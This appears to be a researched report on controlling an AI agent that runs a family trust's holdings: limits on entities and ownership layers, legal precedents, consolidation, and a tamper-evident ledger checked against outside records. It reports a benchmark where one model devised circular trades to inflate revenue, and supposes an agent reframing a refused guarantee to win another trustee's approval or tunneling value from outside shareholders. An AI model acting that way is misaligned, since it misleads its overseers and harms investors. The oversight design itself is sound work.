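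Cohen and Lou measured the delay by calculating what an investor could have earned from it. Each month, the investor would buy the companies whose imitations had just done best and bet against those whose imitations had done worst. Before trading costs, this would have earned 0.95% a month, even though the companies averaged only 2.64 businesses each. *The complexity of firms and information processing* (van Duijvenbode, 2023), a master's thesis that repeated the exercise with data up to 2021, found a smaller return of 0.60%.

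Companies with several businesses differ from simpler ones in other ways, such as being larger. Cohen and Lou therefore followed companies that started with one business and later added others, for three years before and after the change. After allowing for industry-wide movements, they found that the imitation predicted a company's returns only once it had several businesses. Stock analysts also updated their forecasts for simple companies first. Analysts don't have to trade on their forecasts, so the delay probably came from the difficulty of working out what the news meant. This is fairly good evidence that complexity caused the delay, although a merger also changes a company in other ways.

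Complexity can also lead to mistakes inside a company. Between 1996 and 1999, the US government relaxed its limits on banks' other lines of business. In *Business complexity and risk management*, Chernobai, Ozdagli and Wang (2021) compared banks that the limits had constrained with other banks and with financial firms that the limits had never covered. The banks that gained the most freedom later had more frequent and larger losses from causes such as fraud, software failures and badly executed transactions. In an earlier version of the study, Chernobai and colleagues noted that these banks' ordinary performance measures typically improved at the same time, and that losses came to light on average about four years after the events that caused them. Given such a delay, the trust's two good years with 140 entities are weak evidence that its agent has avoided mistakes.

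However, both studies measured lines of business, and a company can have more or fewer entities than lines of business. *Measures of Global Bank Complexity* (Cetorelli and Goldberg, 2014) distinguishes the number of entities in a bank from the range of its businesses and the spread of its locations. The evidence on the number of entities alone is weaker and more mixed.

Carmassi and Herring found that the average number of subsidiaries per bank doubled from 500 in 2002 to about 1,000 in 2013. Earlier researchers had found that bigger banks had more subsidiaries, but this relationship was no longer statistically significant once Carmassi and Herring accounted for changes over time. Large mergers were still associated with more subsidiaries. They suspected that some of the growth was due to poor housekeeping, because forming a new company can be easier than finding an old one to reuse. An AI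 agent that can form companies in minutes would have the same reason to create new ones instead of reusing those it has.

Having many entities can make a crisis harder to manage. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, its companies entered separate legal proceedings in different countries. Information became so scattered that it was virtually impossible to preserve the value of the business as a working whole.

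A bank with more entities is not necessarily more likely to fail. *Complexity and Riskiness of Banking Organizations* (Buch and Goldberg, 2021) reviews studies by researchers at thirteen central banks and the Bank for International Settlements. Banks' individual risk tended to rise with complexity in Colombia, France and Hong Kong, but some kinds of complexity were associated with lower risk in Spain, Poland and Portugal. A bank that operates in many places can offset a loss in one with profits from another, but its head office also has more managers to supervise.

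The closest thing to a test of an entity limit is a US rule that requires large banks to write "living wills", or plans for closing themselves down in an orderly way. Correa and Goldberg's *Bank Complexity, Governance, and Risk* studied large US banking groups from 1996 to 2018 and found that rules aimed at organizational complexity significantly reduced it. The banks became less of a danger to the wider financial system but more likely to run short of cash. Because the pressure to simplify came from outside, this is better evidence of cause than a comparison between banks that chose their own structures. The trust is not a bank, however, so the result gives it at most a reason to hold more cash while it closes companies.

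### The case for separate companies

A low limit can make holdings harder to understand by forcing the agent to merge things that were clearer apart. The legal scholars Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman used the term asset partitioning for the way the law sets aside a pool of property for the creditors of one business. Holding a trust's ships and rental buildings in separate companies protects the ships from a tenant's lawsuit and the buildings from the shipping company's lenders, so a bank that lends against a building can study that building alone.

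The trustees benefit from the same separation. Suppose a rental building earns $300,000 a year and a restaurant loses $250,000. If each is in its own company, the restaurant's losses are obvious. If the agent merges the two companies to free up a place under the limit, the trustees may see only one company with a profit of $50,000, and keep the restaurant open for years.

Cohen and Lou's results partly support this objection, since investors understood single-business companies fastest. An entity limit that pushed ten businesses into two companies would create companies that investors are slow to understand. But large companies with several businesses often keep them in separate subsidiaries already, and the whole is evidently still hard to understand. The trust probably needs to limit the number of different businesses as well as the number of entities.

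Separate accounts for each business can recover some of the detail lost in a merger. American accounting rules have long required listed companies to report the sales, earnings and assets of any line of business that makes up more than 10% of their sales. The trust could apply the same threshold inside each of its companies. This would show the restaurant's results separately, but it would not protect the building from the restaurant's creditors. It also would not make everything clear, because the companies that investors were slow to price were already publishing such reports.

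The law sometimes requires an agent to set up a separate entity. Carmassi and Herring found that 28 of the most important banks had on average 2.6 times as many subsidiaries as the 28 largest companies outside finance. They thought the likely reason was regulation, which often makes banks put an activity in a separate company. If the trust exempted legally required entities from its limit, the agent could get around the limit by choosing businesses that require many of them. It is safer to count those entities toward the limit and have the agent plan for them.

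A low count also doesn't guarantee a simple structure. The Center for Financial Stability's brief on *The Intrafirm Complexity of Systemically Important Financial Institutions* (2015) summarizes a study of how large financial groups control their subsidiaries. By the study's measures, insurers were more complex than banks, despite being smaller and having fewer subsidiaries. This somewhat supports the trust's separate limit on layers.

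### Choosing the number

A drafter can start by listing the entities that the holdings need for a specific reason, such as containing a lawsuit, satisfying a lender or complying with foreign law. Suppose the trust owns ten rental buildings, a shipping business, a share in a joint venture and property in two foreign countries. Giving each building, each business interest and each country's property its own company would require fourteen companies. If the agent put two buildings in each company, the trust would need only nine, three fewer than its limit of twelve. A lawsuit over one building could then reach only one other building.

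If the trustees have passed a comprehension test on no more than six entities, the limit should be six, even if the holdings need nine. It is usually better to give up a line of business than to merge unrelated companies, because merging them would lower the count without making the holdings easier to understand.

The trustees also need to know where the money is, because a count of entities doesn't distinguish an empty company from one that holds half of the trust's wealth. Citigroup had 1,945 majority-owned subsidiaries in June 2014, but Carmassi and Herring could identify only 31 with assets above $10 billion. Cohen and Lou used the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of each part's share. For the chocolate, taco and light bulb company, it is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.34. Dividing 1 by this figure gives 2.9, so the company is about as spread out as one with 2.9 equal businesses. If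 chocolate made up 90% of sales and the others 5% each, the result would be 1.2. The trust could calculate the same figure from the value of its entities to see where its trustees should spend most of their time. It should not use the figure to exempt small entities from the limit, since a company with no assets can still guarantee a large loan.

The limit is probably too high if nobody can explain why a particular company exists, if dormant companies pile up, or if the trustees can describe "the housing business" but can't answer questions about the companies within it. It may be too low if unrelated businesses start to share a company, if lenders who once accepted a single building as security begin asking for guarantees from the rest of the group, or if the agent hires outside firms for work that a subsidiary would normally do. If the agent stays at the limit of twelve for months and keeps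 asking for exceptions, that could be a sign of either problem, so the trustees should find out why it wants a thirteenth company before they change the limit.

People who are unsure what limit to set should start with a low one, because adding companies is much quicker than removing them. A company in the middle of a lawsuit, for example, may have to stay open until the case ends. JPMorgan Chase had 5,384 subsidiaries after its acquisitions in 2008, by the Federal Reserve's count, and by June 2013 it had cut that number by only a quarter.

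## Limiting how deeply entities own one another

The trustees' draft rule limits nesting to two layers because a long chain can be hard to control even when it stays within the entity limit. The United States, Israel and India have limited layers of companies by law, and in Israel and India groups could comply while keeping most of what they had.

### What a long chain does to control and money

Suppose the trust directly owned 1,000 companies. Nobody could remember them all, but a trustee who looked up any one of them would find the trust listed as its owner, and the trust could replace its directors with a single vote. Now suppose the trust owned six companies in a chain, with each company owning the next. The trustees could learn the list in a minute, but they could vote only in the top company. To replace the directors of the bottom company, they would need the fifth company's vote, which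 that company's directors control. If the directors at every layer resisted, the trustees would have to replace six boards in order from the top, which would take 18 weeks at three weeks per board.

Outside investors add a second difficulty. If the trust owns 51% of a company, it can outvote everyone else but receives only 51% of the profits. If that company owns 51% of a second company, the trust still controls both, but its economic share of the second company (the part of that company's profits and losses that reaches the trust) is 0.51 × 0.51, or about 26%. After *n* layers the share is 0.51ⁿ.

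| Layers, with 51% held at each | Trust's economic share of the lowest company | Shareholders' money that $10 million could control there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | $20 million |
| 2 | 26% | $38 million |
| 4 | 6.8% | $148 million |
| 6 | 1.8% | $568 million |

The figures in the last column hold if each company owns nothing except its stake in the next. They show why an agent that wants to grow might like long chains. Control can also require much less than 51%. Kandel, Kosenko and colleagues (2013) note in *The Great Pyramids of America*, a history of American business groups, that 20% is often enough because small shareholders seldom vote. Four layers at 20% would leave the trust with 0.16% of the profits. The largest Canadian group of the 1990s, controlled by a branch of the Bronfman family, had more than 500 companies in 16 layers.

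These small shares give even an obedient agent a reason to cheat other investors. Suppose the company at the sixth layer overpays a company that the trust owns outright by $1 million. The trust gains $1 million and bears only about $18,000 of the loss through its share of the chain, while outside shareholders bear the rest. Economists call this tunneling. An agent told only to grow the trust's money might find many such deals, and the trustees might not learn of them until the other shareholders' lawyers contact them.

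Even without outside shareholders, a chain can be dangerous if its companies borrow. Suppose the bottom company owns property worth $64 million and each of the six companies owes half the value of what it owns. The bottom company's shares are then worth $32 million, the shares of the company above it are worth $16 million, and so on up to the trust's stake, which is worth $1 million. A fall of less than 2% in the property's value would wipe out that stake. Something like this happened to American electricity companies in the early 1930s. The Insull group, the third largest in the industry, had borrowed heavily, and its companies insured one another against losses, so they failed together.

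### The American utility law of 1935

By 1930, 19 groups controlled 90% of the companies that generated electricity in the United States. President Franklin Roosevelt saw such concentrated power as a threat to consumers, shareholders and democracy, and Congress passed the Public Utility Holding Company Act in 1935. A holding company is one that controls others through their shares. The Act covered only holding companies with electricity or gas businesses, so it left out about four in five of the large groups that Kandel and colleagues studied.

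Section 11(b)(2) of the statute *P.U.H.C.A. of 1935* (1935) required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of investments, to make each holding company give up control of any subsidiary "which itself has a subsidiary company which is a holding company". Suppose A owns B, B owns C, and C owns a power company. B's subsidiary C is a holding company, so A must give up control of B. If A owned C directly, the chain would satisfy this rule.

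A group could therefore keep two holding companies, one above the other, with power companies beneath them. Kandel and colleagues describe the limit as two tiers, a holding company and its operating subsidiaries, but the wording allows one more. The same paragraph gave the SEC a broader duty to ensure that no company's existence would "unduly or unnecessarily complicate" the group's structure. This duty is close to what the trustees want, although it depends on a regulator's judgment of what is unnecessary.

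Under the paragraph, the SEC could restructure companies that were not holding companies, or whose main business was running a utility, only to distribute votes fairly. Existing groups had to comply within one year of an SEC order, though the SEC could allow one more year. If a group still did not comply, a court could take possession of its companies and appoint someone to sell them.

Lawsuits delayed serious enforcement of the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 until 1940 and continued until 1946. Among surviving groups that mainly ran utilities, the average number of ownership levels fell from four in 1940 to two in 1950. But other laws also discouraged deep groups. From 1935, a federal tax applied to dividends that one company paid to another, unless the recipient owned more than 85% of the payer, so profits from the bottom of a long chain could be taxed several times. Of the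 104 publicly traded companies that left business groups between 1937 and 1950, only 34 were on the SEC's list for restructuring under the Act. Congress repealed the Act in 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Repeal of the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935* (2006).

### Israel's law of 2013

Israel adopted its limit to increase competition and to stop a few families from controlling much of the stock market with little of their own money. The OECD's *Case study on Israel* reports that a government committee found three or more tiers in 58% of the country's company groups. The committee had first planned to rely on stronger rights for minority shareholders. Its final report in 2012 instead recommended a limit on tiers, partly because this would be easier for companies to follow and for regulators to enforce than a rule about the gap between an owner's votes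 and economic share.

The law, which parliament passed in December 2013, limited new groups to two layers. Existing groups had to come down to three by 2017 and two by the end of 2019. But a company counted as a layer only if its shares or debt traded on the Tel Aviv Stock Exchange, so a group could add any number of private companies without using a layer.

The limit flattened the groups it covered. The committee had found more than 70 listed companies in the third tier or below, and by the end of 2018 only eight remained. *Regulatory Measures to Dismantle Pyramidal Business Groups* (Hamdani, Kosenko and Yafeh, 2020) reports that by the end of 2019 no group had more than two levels, and that the number of groups had fallen from 34 in 2008 to 13.

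However, in 21 cases a group complied by merging two of its own companies, or by buying out a company's outside shareholders and taking it off the exchange, so the same family still controlled the same businesses. A buyout protects the outside shareholders, who leave with cash, but it doesn't simplify the family's holdings. It may make them harder for outsiders to follow, because a private company usually publishes less. The decline had also begun before the law, and Hamdani and colleagues found that most groups that sold companies to outsiders after 2013 did so because they were in financial trouble.

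### India's rules of 2017

India's Companies Act of 2013 let the government limit how many layers of subsidiaries a company could have, but in 2016 an official committee proposed dropping the provision because limits would make it harder for companies to organize themselves and raise money. The government went ahead with limits after reports that businesses were diverting or laundering money through shell companies, which do little or no real business, according to KPMG's *MCA notifies provisions relating to restriction on layers of subsidiaries* (2017).

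The *Companies (Restriction on number of layers) Rules, 2017* (2017) forbid a company to have "more than two layers of subsidiaries". They then make several exceptions:

- One layer made up of wholly owned subsidiaries does not count.
- An Indian company may buy a foreign company that has more than two layers of its own, if that country's law allows them.
- Banks, insurers, government companies and the larger finance companies are exempt.
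- Groups that already had more layers could keep them, but had to report them within 150 days and could add no more. If such a group later removed a layer, it could not put it back unless it was still within the ordinary limit.

The exceptions allow a group to have far more than two layers. One example is an Indian manufacturer whose Indian subsidiaries also run real businesses. The subsidiaries need to run real businesses in this example because a separate provision restricts chains of investment companies.

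| Layer below the manufacturer | Company | Stake held by the company above | Does the layer count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Indian subsidiary | 100% | No, as the one wholly owned layer |
| 2 | Another Indian subsidiary | 51% | Yes |
| 3 | Foreign company, bought along with its subsidiaries | 51% | Yes |
| 4 to 7 | Chain of subsidiaries that the foreign company already had | 51% at each layer | No, because they came with the purchase |

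The group has seven layers, but only two count toward the limit. The manufacturer's economic share of the lowest company is 1.8%, the same as in a chain of six companies, each 51% owned by the one above it. If the foreign company had come with ten layers beneath it, the group would have thirteen and could still comply.

Small changes in ownership stakes can matter more than the length of the chain. In an example from KPMG, an Indian company owns a Mauritian company, which owns a Cypriot company, which owns a British company. If the Indian company owns all of the Mauritian company, the chain is lawful. If it owns only 95%, the British company is one layer too many, although the chain looks the same on an ownership chart.

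It is also unclear what counts as a layer. *Layering of Subsidiaries* (2024), an analysis by the Indian law firm AZB & Partners, takes the word to mean companies one beneath another, but warns that a technical reading might also cover companies side by side. The firm was also unsure whether the uncounted layer must be directly below the parent, and whether a company may form a deep foreign group or only buy one. These questions were still open more than six years after the rules took effect.

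The fines are small, up to 10,000 rupees plus up to 1,000 for each further day. An offender who broke the rules for a year would owe at most 374,000 rupees, or less than $6,000 at the exchange rate of the time. Bharat Vasani, a former general counsel of the Tata group, told BloombergQuint for its article *Companies Act* that the exceptions left the rules with "hardly any impact". The lawyer Lalit Kumar complained in the same article that a company with a genuine reason for a third layer had nobody to ask for permission. Both criticisms seem right, because the rules do little to restrict a group that buys its layers abroad but make no allowance for one that needs a single extra company at home.

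### Whether the limits helped investors

Share prices from the 1930s suggest that investors expected the American law to do harm. Mahoney (2012), in *The Public Utility Pyramids*, found that holding companies at the top of groups and their subsidiaries both lost value when the Act became more likely to pass and gained value when it became less likely. If the top companies had mainly been taking value from their subsidiaries, the subsidiaries' shares should have risen when the Act became more likely to pass. But the Act also restricted loans within groups and the areas in which groups could operate, so the fall in prices cannot be attributed to the depth limit alone.

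*Organizational Form and Firm Performance* (Pérez-González, 2015), another study of the Act, found that more than 40% of the companies in its sample became independent. It compared companies by how geographically scattered their groups were, so it is better evidence about breaking up groups than about flattening them.

Abuse by controlling owners may have fallen in Israel, but stronger voting rights for minority shareholders, introduced in 2011, are a more plausible cause than the limit on layers. A buyer who wants control of a company usually pays more per share than the market price, and a large premium suggests that controllers can get benefits that other shareholders don't. The OECD reports that the average premium in Israel was 27% in deals from the 1990s and 4.6% in deals between 2006 and 2014. The later figure comes from only 13 deals, and the limit on layers did not fully apply until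 the end of 2019.

Evidence about investment is even weaker. Hamdani and colleagues note that before the law, Israeli group companies grew relatively slowly and spent relatively little on research. That does not show how the limit affected investment, though it may be a reason to distrust such groups. The Indian commentaries give no figures for company value, investment or fraud after 2017.

All these laws also had a different purpose from the trust's rule. They protected the public and outside shareholders from controllers who often understood their own groups very well, whereas in the trust, the people at the top are the ones who may be confused. Share prices and control premiums can't show whether an owner can trace a debt through a chain. Testing this would require showing people corporate groups of equal size but different depths and asking them to predict what would happen. The laws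 are better evidence of how groups get around a limit on layers, and the trust's agent could use the same methods.

### A depth rule for the family trust

The trust's rule could set each entity's depth at one more than that of its deepest owner, with the trust at zero, and limit depth to two. If the trust owns company A directly, A is at depth one. If A and the trust each own half of company B, B is at depth two, because A is its deepest owner. If B owned shares in a third entity, that entity would be at depth three and break the rule, even if the trust also owned part of it directly.

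Wholly owned companies should count toward the limit, unlike in India. They can still borrow, sign leases and guarantee another company's loan, and the trustees have to trace their debts like those of any other company. Private companies should count for the same reason. India's exception makes some sense for a law about abuse, because a wholly owned company has no outside shareholders to cheat.

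Two layers is a reasonable limit, though the three laws do not prove it, since each counts its two layers differently. One layer would be easier to follow, and Delaware's draft bill would nearly impose that limit by forbidding one AIC to own another. But the trustees may want a single housing company above several rental companies, so that they can sell the rental companies together. With two layers, they can trace any company to the trust by asking who owns it and who owns that owner.

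The agent should not create circular ownership, in which a company owns part of one of its own owners. Suppose the trust owns 51% of A, A owns 51% of B, and B owns the other 49% of A. Each company has $10 million of property, so A is worth $10 million plus 51% of B, and B is worth $10 million plus 49% of A. Solving the two equations gives about $20.1 million for A and $19.9 million for B. The two companies therefore appear to be worth $40 million, although they own only $20 million of property. The trust's share of that property is worth about $10.3 million, and B's outside shareholders own the other $9.7 million.

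Loops can also take away the trust's control. If B's stake in A rose to 51%, B could outvote the trust in A, and the agent might be running both companies. Some countries' laws stop a subsidiary from voting its parent's shares, but a trust with companies in nine jurisdictions should not depend on that. Managers in Japan appear to have used such holdings deliberately. After the American occupation broke up the family pyramids, companies exchanged shares until most of each company belonged to the other members of its group, which protected them from takeovers. Hamdani and colleagues report that individuals held about 70% of Japanese shares in 1949–50, but that their holdings fell back to the prewar level by the mid-1950s.

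The definition of depth makes ownership loops easy to detect. If A and B own each other, each would have to be one level deeper than the other, which is impossible. An accountant who cannot assign every entity a depth has therefore found a loop.

**Partial stakes.** An entity should count as a layer whenever it counts toward the entity limit. The agent must add up the stakes held by all the trust's companies, as the Israeli law does. Otherwise, three of them could each buy 20% of a fourth company and stay below the 25% threshold. A small stake in a large listed company would not count, and neither would that company's subsidiaries, so the agent could still buy ordinary shares.

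The rule should also allow no more than one partly owned link in any chain. For example, the trust could own 51% of a joint venture that owns all of a property company, giving the trust a 51% economic share of both. The rule would then prohibit selling 49% of the property company to outsiders, which would reduce the trust's share of it to 26%. South Korea has used a looser version, with minimum stakes at each level that reached 100% at the fourth.

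Even with one partial link, the trust would gain 49 cents from every dollar that the agent unfairly moved from the joint venture to a company the trust wholly owned. Deals between a partly owned company and the trust's other companies should therefore need the outside partners' consent. Israel requires something similar for unusual deals between a listed company and its controlling shareholder.

A ban on third layers with no exceptions would sometimes force the agent to turn down a good loan because the lender wanted one more company in the chain. The trustees could allow a third layer if they approve it in writing, can answer prediction questions about that chain, and set an end date for the permission. They should allow only one such chain at a time. If the agent buys a business with too many layers, it should have a year to remove the extra ones, and the purchase must still fit within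 the entity limit.

The trust also needs a rule for the six layers it already owns. Letting them stay permanently, as India did, would leave the trustees with the structure that made them want a rule. Forcing the agent to remove four layers in a month could mean selling companies cheaply or breaking loan agreements. A workable schedule would ban new layers immediately, limit the total to four after one year and two after two years, and bar the agent from restoring any layer it had removed.

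The agent may try to meet these dates by merging companies, as many Israeli groups did. Before each merger, an accountant should check which property would become exposed to the other company's debts, because a merger ends the legal separation between the companies' assets. Transferring a company's shares to an owner higher up the chain would often be better, because it reduces the depth without combining debts. The transfer may need a lender's consent or create a tax bill, so the agent should start with the companies that owe the least.

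## Keeping a standardized ledger

An ownership chart doesn't show what each company earns, what it owes or where its money went last month, even when there are only twelve entities in two layers. The trustees need the standardized ledger that their draft rule requires to see this. The agent will write most of the entries, so the rule must specify what an entry contains and which outside records an accountant will compare it with.

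### What an entry must contain

In double-entry bookkeeping, every transaction appears in at least two accounts, with total debits equal to total credits. Suppose one of the trust's companies buys a warehouse for $2 million, using $500,000 in cash and a $1.5 million loan. The ledger must show a new $2 million building, $500,000 less cash and a new $1.5 million debt. If the agent entered the building and the cash but left out the loan, the books would not balance. But they would still balance if the agent left out the whole purchase, or misstated the price and the loan by the same amount.

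| Part of the entry | For the warehouse | What the trustees could not tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts from a fixed list | Buildings, cash, bank loans | Whether one company's "repairs" are another's "improvements" |
| Identifiers | A permanent code each for the buyer, the seller and the bank | Whether three loans come from the same lender |
| Instruction | The trustees' written approval to buy rental property for up to $2.5 million | Whether the agent had permission |
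| Valuation method | Purchase price | Whether a later gain is more than the agent's opinion |
| Evidence | Sale contract, loan agreement, bank statement | Whether the purchase happened |

An agent that can invent accounts can put a loss in one that nobody looks at. A fixed list of accounts also reduces honest mistakes. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025), the accounting-software company Digits found that fewer transactions went to the wrong account when its system blocked suggestions outside the client's own list.

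Valuation needs the most care because an agent can mislead the trustees with figures that are each defensible. If it uses the market price for buildings that have gained value and the purchase price for buildings that have lost value, the total will be too high. The ledger should show the purchase price beside every later estimate, identify who made the estimate, and mark any change of method.

The instruction matters more for an AI agent than for an ordinary bookkeeper, who rarely decides what to buy. In *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, Gong (2026) argues that once an agent can start payments, market participants need to know who authorized each one, what mandate limited it, which counterparty the agent chose and whether the service was delivered.

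*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) proves that if a rule depends on information that the records never include, nobody can tell from those records whether the agent obeyed it, however many events they contain. For example, the trust requires outside partners' consent to deals between a partly owned company and the trust's other companies. If the ledger has no field for consent, even a complete list of such deals will not show which ones broke the rule. The drafter should therefore go through the trust's rules one at a time and add whatever field each one needs.

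Nian and colleagues also want more than a financial ledger usually holds. They think an auditor must be able to establish what an agent did, in what context, whether it complied, who was responsible and whether the evidence is trustworthy. Context includes failed attempts. Suppose the agent asks to guarantee a partner's loan and one trustee refuses. The agent then renames the guarantee a "support agreement" and gets another trustee to approve it. The ledger would show only an approved transaction, so the trust would also need a log of refused and repeated requests, linked to the ledger by transaction number, to find out how the agent got that approval.

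### A loan between two of the trust's companies

Suppose the trust directly owns all of a housing company and all of a shipping company, and the housing company lends the shipping company $400,000. The housing company's books now show a new $400,000 asset, the loan, and $400,000 less cash. The shipping company's books show $400,000 more cash and a new debt of the same size.

An accountant consolidates the books to see the group as a whole, adding the companies' accounts together and removing whatever the companies owe, sell or pay to one another.

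| After the loan | Housing company | Shipping company | Removed | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | $600,000 | $500,000 | – | $1,100,000 |
| Buildings and ships | $3,000,000 | $1,500,000 | – | $4,500,000 |
| Loan to the shipping company | $400,000 | – | −$400,000 | – |
| **Total assets** | $4,000,000 | $2,000,000 | −$400,000 | $5,600,000 |
| Debts to outsiders | $1,800,000 | $700,000 | – | $2,500,000 |
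| Debt to the housing company | – | $400,000 | −$400,000 | – |
| **Total debts** | $1,800,000 | $1,100,000 | −$400,000 | $2,500,000 |
| **Assets minus debts** | $2,200,000 | $900,000 | – | $3,100,000 |

The loan leaves the group's cash, property and outside debts unchanged. If the loan were counted, the group would appear to own $6 million instead of $5.6 million. An agent could pass the same $400,000 around a ring of ten companies and add $4 million to the unadjusted total.

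Interest cancels out in the same way. At 5%, the shipping company pays $20,000 a year, which is its expense and the housing company's income, so the group's profit does not change. If the housing company sells the shipping company a $500,000 garage for $700,000, the group still owns a garage that cost $500,000, so the $200,000 profit should not count until an outsider buys it. The accountant must also remove the trust's shares in both companies, or the group's accounts would count the buildings twice, once as buildings and once as shares in the company that owns them.

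If the trust owned only 51% of the shipping company, the group column would normally still include all of the company's ships. A separate line would have to show that $441,000, or 49% of the company's $900,000 net value, belonged to other people.

Consolidation also removes information that the trustees need. If the shipping company fails, the housing company may lose $400,000, but the group column doesn't show this risk. The trustees should see both the consolidated accounts and a separate list of the dealings that the accountant removed to produce them. The identifiers make this list easy to compile, and software can flag a loan that appears as $400,000 in one company's books and $380,000 in the other's. However, matching entries are only weak evidence that the amount is correct if the same agent wrote both.

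Consolidation does not remove some misleading deals because the other party is an outsider. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), six AI agents ran a simulated coffee supply chain for 90 days. Under pressure to meet performance targets, GPT-6 Astra devised circular trades that inflated revenue or net income. Whether these trades went ahead depended on the rival, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused them. If the trust's agent found a willing partner, the ledger could record every sale accurately and still give a false picture of the business. An accountant could use the identifiers to find outsiders who both buy from and sell to the trust, then ask what each deal was for.

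### What an append-only record guarantees

In an append-only ledger, the agent can add entries but cannot change or delete old ones. If it enters a $12,000 repair as $21,000, it must add a second entry that subtracts $9,000, and anyone can see both. Without this protection, an agent could lose money in March and change the March entries in April to hide the loss.

Nian and colleagues rank records by how well they resist tampering. The weakest have no protection, and the next level is append-only. Stronger records also link their entries with hashes, short codes calculated from an entry's contents. Each entry includes the hash of the one before it, so changing an entry breaks the links that follow. At the highest level, entries carry digital signatures, which outsiders can check without relying on the system that produced them.

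An agent that controlled the entire ledger could still change an entry and recalculate all the later hashes. To prevent this, the accountant should receive the latest hash every day and store it where the agent cannot reach it. Tamper protection appears to add little delay. In tests by Nian and colleagues, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. However, only two of the existing approaches they surveyed protected records against tampering.

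An append-only ledger prevents anyone from secretly changing what the agent recorded, so the trustees can later see what the agent claimed and when. But the entries may still be false or incomplete. If the agent records rent that no tenant paid, the ledger will preserve the false entry, and a signature will prove only who made it. The ledger also won't show a debt that the agent never entered. The trustees need another source to check whether the agent's records are correct.

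### Records that the agent does not write

That source should be someone with a reason to object if the entry were wrong. A bank can confirm how much cash it holds for the trust, and a custodian, a firm that keeps shares and bonds for their owners, can confirm which of these it holds for the trust. Land registers list buildings and often the mortgages on them, and company registers list entities and usually their directors. Lenders can confirm what the trust owes them and which of its companies have guaranteed the debt.

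Bank statements should go straight to the accountant. If the agent forwards them, it could alter a statement to match a false entry, or fail to send one for an account it left out of the ledger. The accountant also needs a login that lets her read the accounts but not move money.

Someone checking a trust's ledger has to compare it with outside records in both directions. Looking up each listed asset in the outside records will catch a building that doesn't exist, but not a forgotten loan, because the loan isn't in the ledger. Finding the loan requires starting from the outside records, for example by asking each bank for everything it holds under the trust's identifiers, including closed accounts and guarantees, and searching the registers for companies whose directors or addresses match the trust's.

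Some things will remain hard to confirm. A private guarantee may not appear in any register, and the accountant may have no reason to ask the person who holds it. One remedy is to give the agent no power to sign guarantees alone and to tell lenders so. If the agent signed one anyway, local law would determine whether a court would release the trust from it. The value of an unsold building is a matter of opinion, with no outside record to check, so the accountant should choose the valuer. A bank can confirm that $50,000 went to a roofing firm, but someone may have to visit the building to check that the work was done.

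### How human institutions have fared

Large banks have spent more than a decade trying to meet a similar standard. The financial crisis that began in 2007 revealed that banks' computer systems could not properly track their risks. In response, the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from many countries, published a set of principles known as BCBS 239 in January 2013. Eleven of them apply to banks and cover, for example, whether risk data are accurate, complete and up to date. The largest banks had three years to comply.

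In March 2017, the Basel Committee counted only one bank as fully compliant with BCBS 239, its principles for risk data aggregation, according to A-Team Insight (2017). *Banks struggle with BCBS 239 implementation* put the number at three by the end of that year. The Committee's 2020 report found none, and its 2023 report, *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation*, found two out of 31, using data from June 2022. The 2023 report also found no single principle with which every bank fully complied. Two out of 31 was still the latest count in April 2026, ten years after the deadline, according to Kutler's *After 13 Years, Compliance with the BCBS Risk Data Principles Is Incomplete* (2026).

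These counts make the banks look worse than they were. Full compliance meant the top rating on every principle, and most banks in the 2023 report were at least "largely compliant", meaning they needed only minor improvements. Some ratings may also have fallen because supervisors inspected more closely. But progress was slow. Kutler reports that the average rating rose by only 0.03 between 2019 and 2022, on a scale from 1 to 4.

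The Basel Committee blamed old and fragmented computer systems, manual work, and boards that gave the task too little money and attention. Several banks still had no common definitions for their data. The Committee's 2026 newsletter, *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting*, gives no new count but adds that banks still struggle to trace figures to their origin and to produce unplanned reports in a crisis. Banks with many subsidiaries may also find it hard to combine the subsidiaries' data into figures for the parent.

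The trust has a much easier task than the banks, with twelve entities and no decades-old software, so its ledger won't necessarily fail. The banks' record is still a reason to set the format before the agent builds anything, and to make any business the agent buys adopt it within, say, 90 days. The trustees could also copy the drills that some banks run. Once a quarter, the accountant would ask without warning for a list of everything the trust owed that day, and give the agent 24 hours to produce it.

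The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX shows what can happen without such records. In a November 2022 declaration to the bankruptcy court, John Ray, the new chief executive, said that the group had no accurate list of its bank accounts. Without one, an accountant may not know which banks to ask for statements. Supervisors had approved payments by posting emojis in an online chat, which is a poor record of who approved what, and the founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had often used messaging apps that deleted messages automatically.

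### How well AI systems keep books

AI models' bookkeeping errors grew over time in AccountingBench, a test by the research company Penrose that Public Accountant described in 2025. Penrose asked the models to close the books of a real software business, using a year of its financial data, and compared their results with a human accountant's. After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the human's. Later, the models' balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. Models sometimes recorded transactions before they understood the documents, then struggled to undo the mistakes and gave up. Each month's closing balances are the next month's opening balances, so uncorrected errors carried forward.

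Newer models assign transactions to accounts more accurately than older ones. In Digits' *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants*, five general-purpose models outperformed outsourced human accountants on 2,000 transactions from four businesses. The best model got 81% right, which means 380 mistakes. With extra context and tools, the best score was 87%. In an earlier Digits test, reported by Public Accountant, no general-purpose model had exceeded 70%. Digits sells the product that won the newer test with 97.8%, so its comparison needs an independent repeat. Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting* reports a best score of 77.3% on another vendor's test of 101 accounting workflows.

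Month-end work is harder. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 tasks, such as reconciling two sets of records or calculating expenses a company owed but had not yet paid. Accounting experts wrote the tasks around ten invented companies. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the grading criteria on average. Each model tried each task eight times, and none got more than 2.6% of the tasks fully right on all eight attempts. On 93 of the 160 tasks, no model got a fully correct result on any attempt.

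These scores probably understate how well a model would do on routine work, because Benchek and colleagues deliberately chose tasks from sets on which three earlier models had scored poorly. Models released since, such as GPT-6 Astra, may also do better. But the test didn't cover consolidation or groups of companies, and the trust's ledger depends on both.

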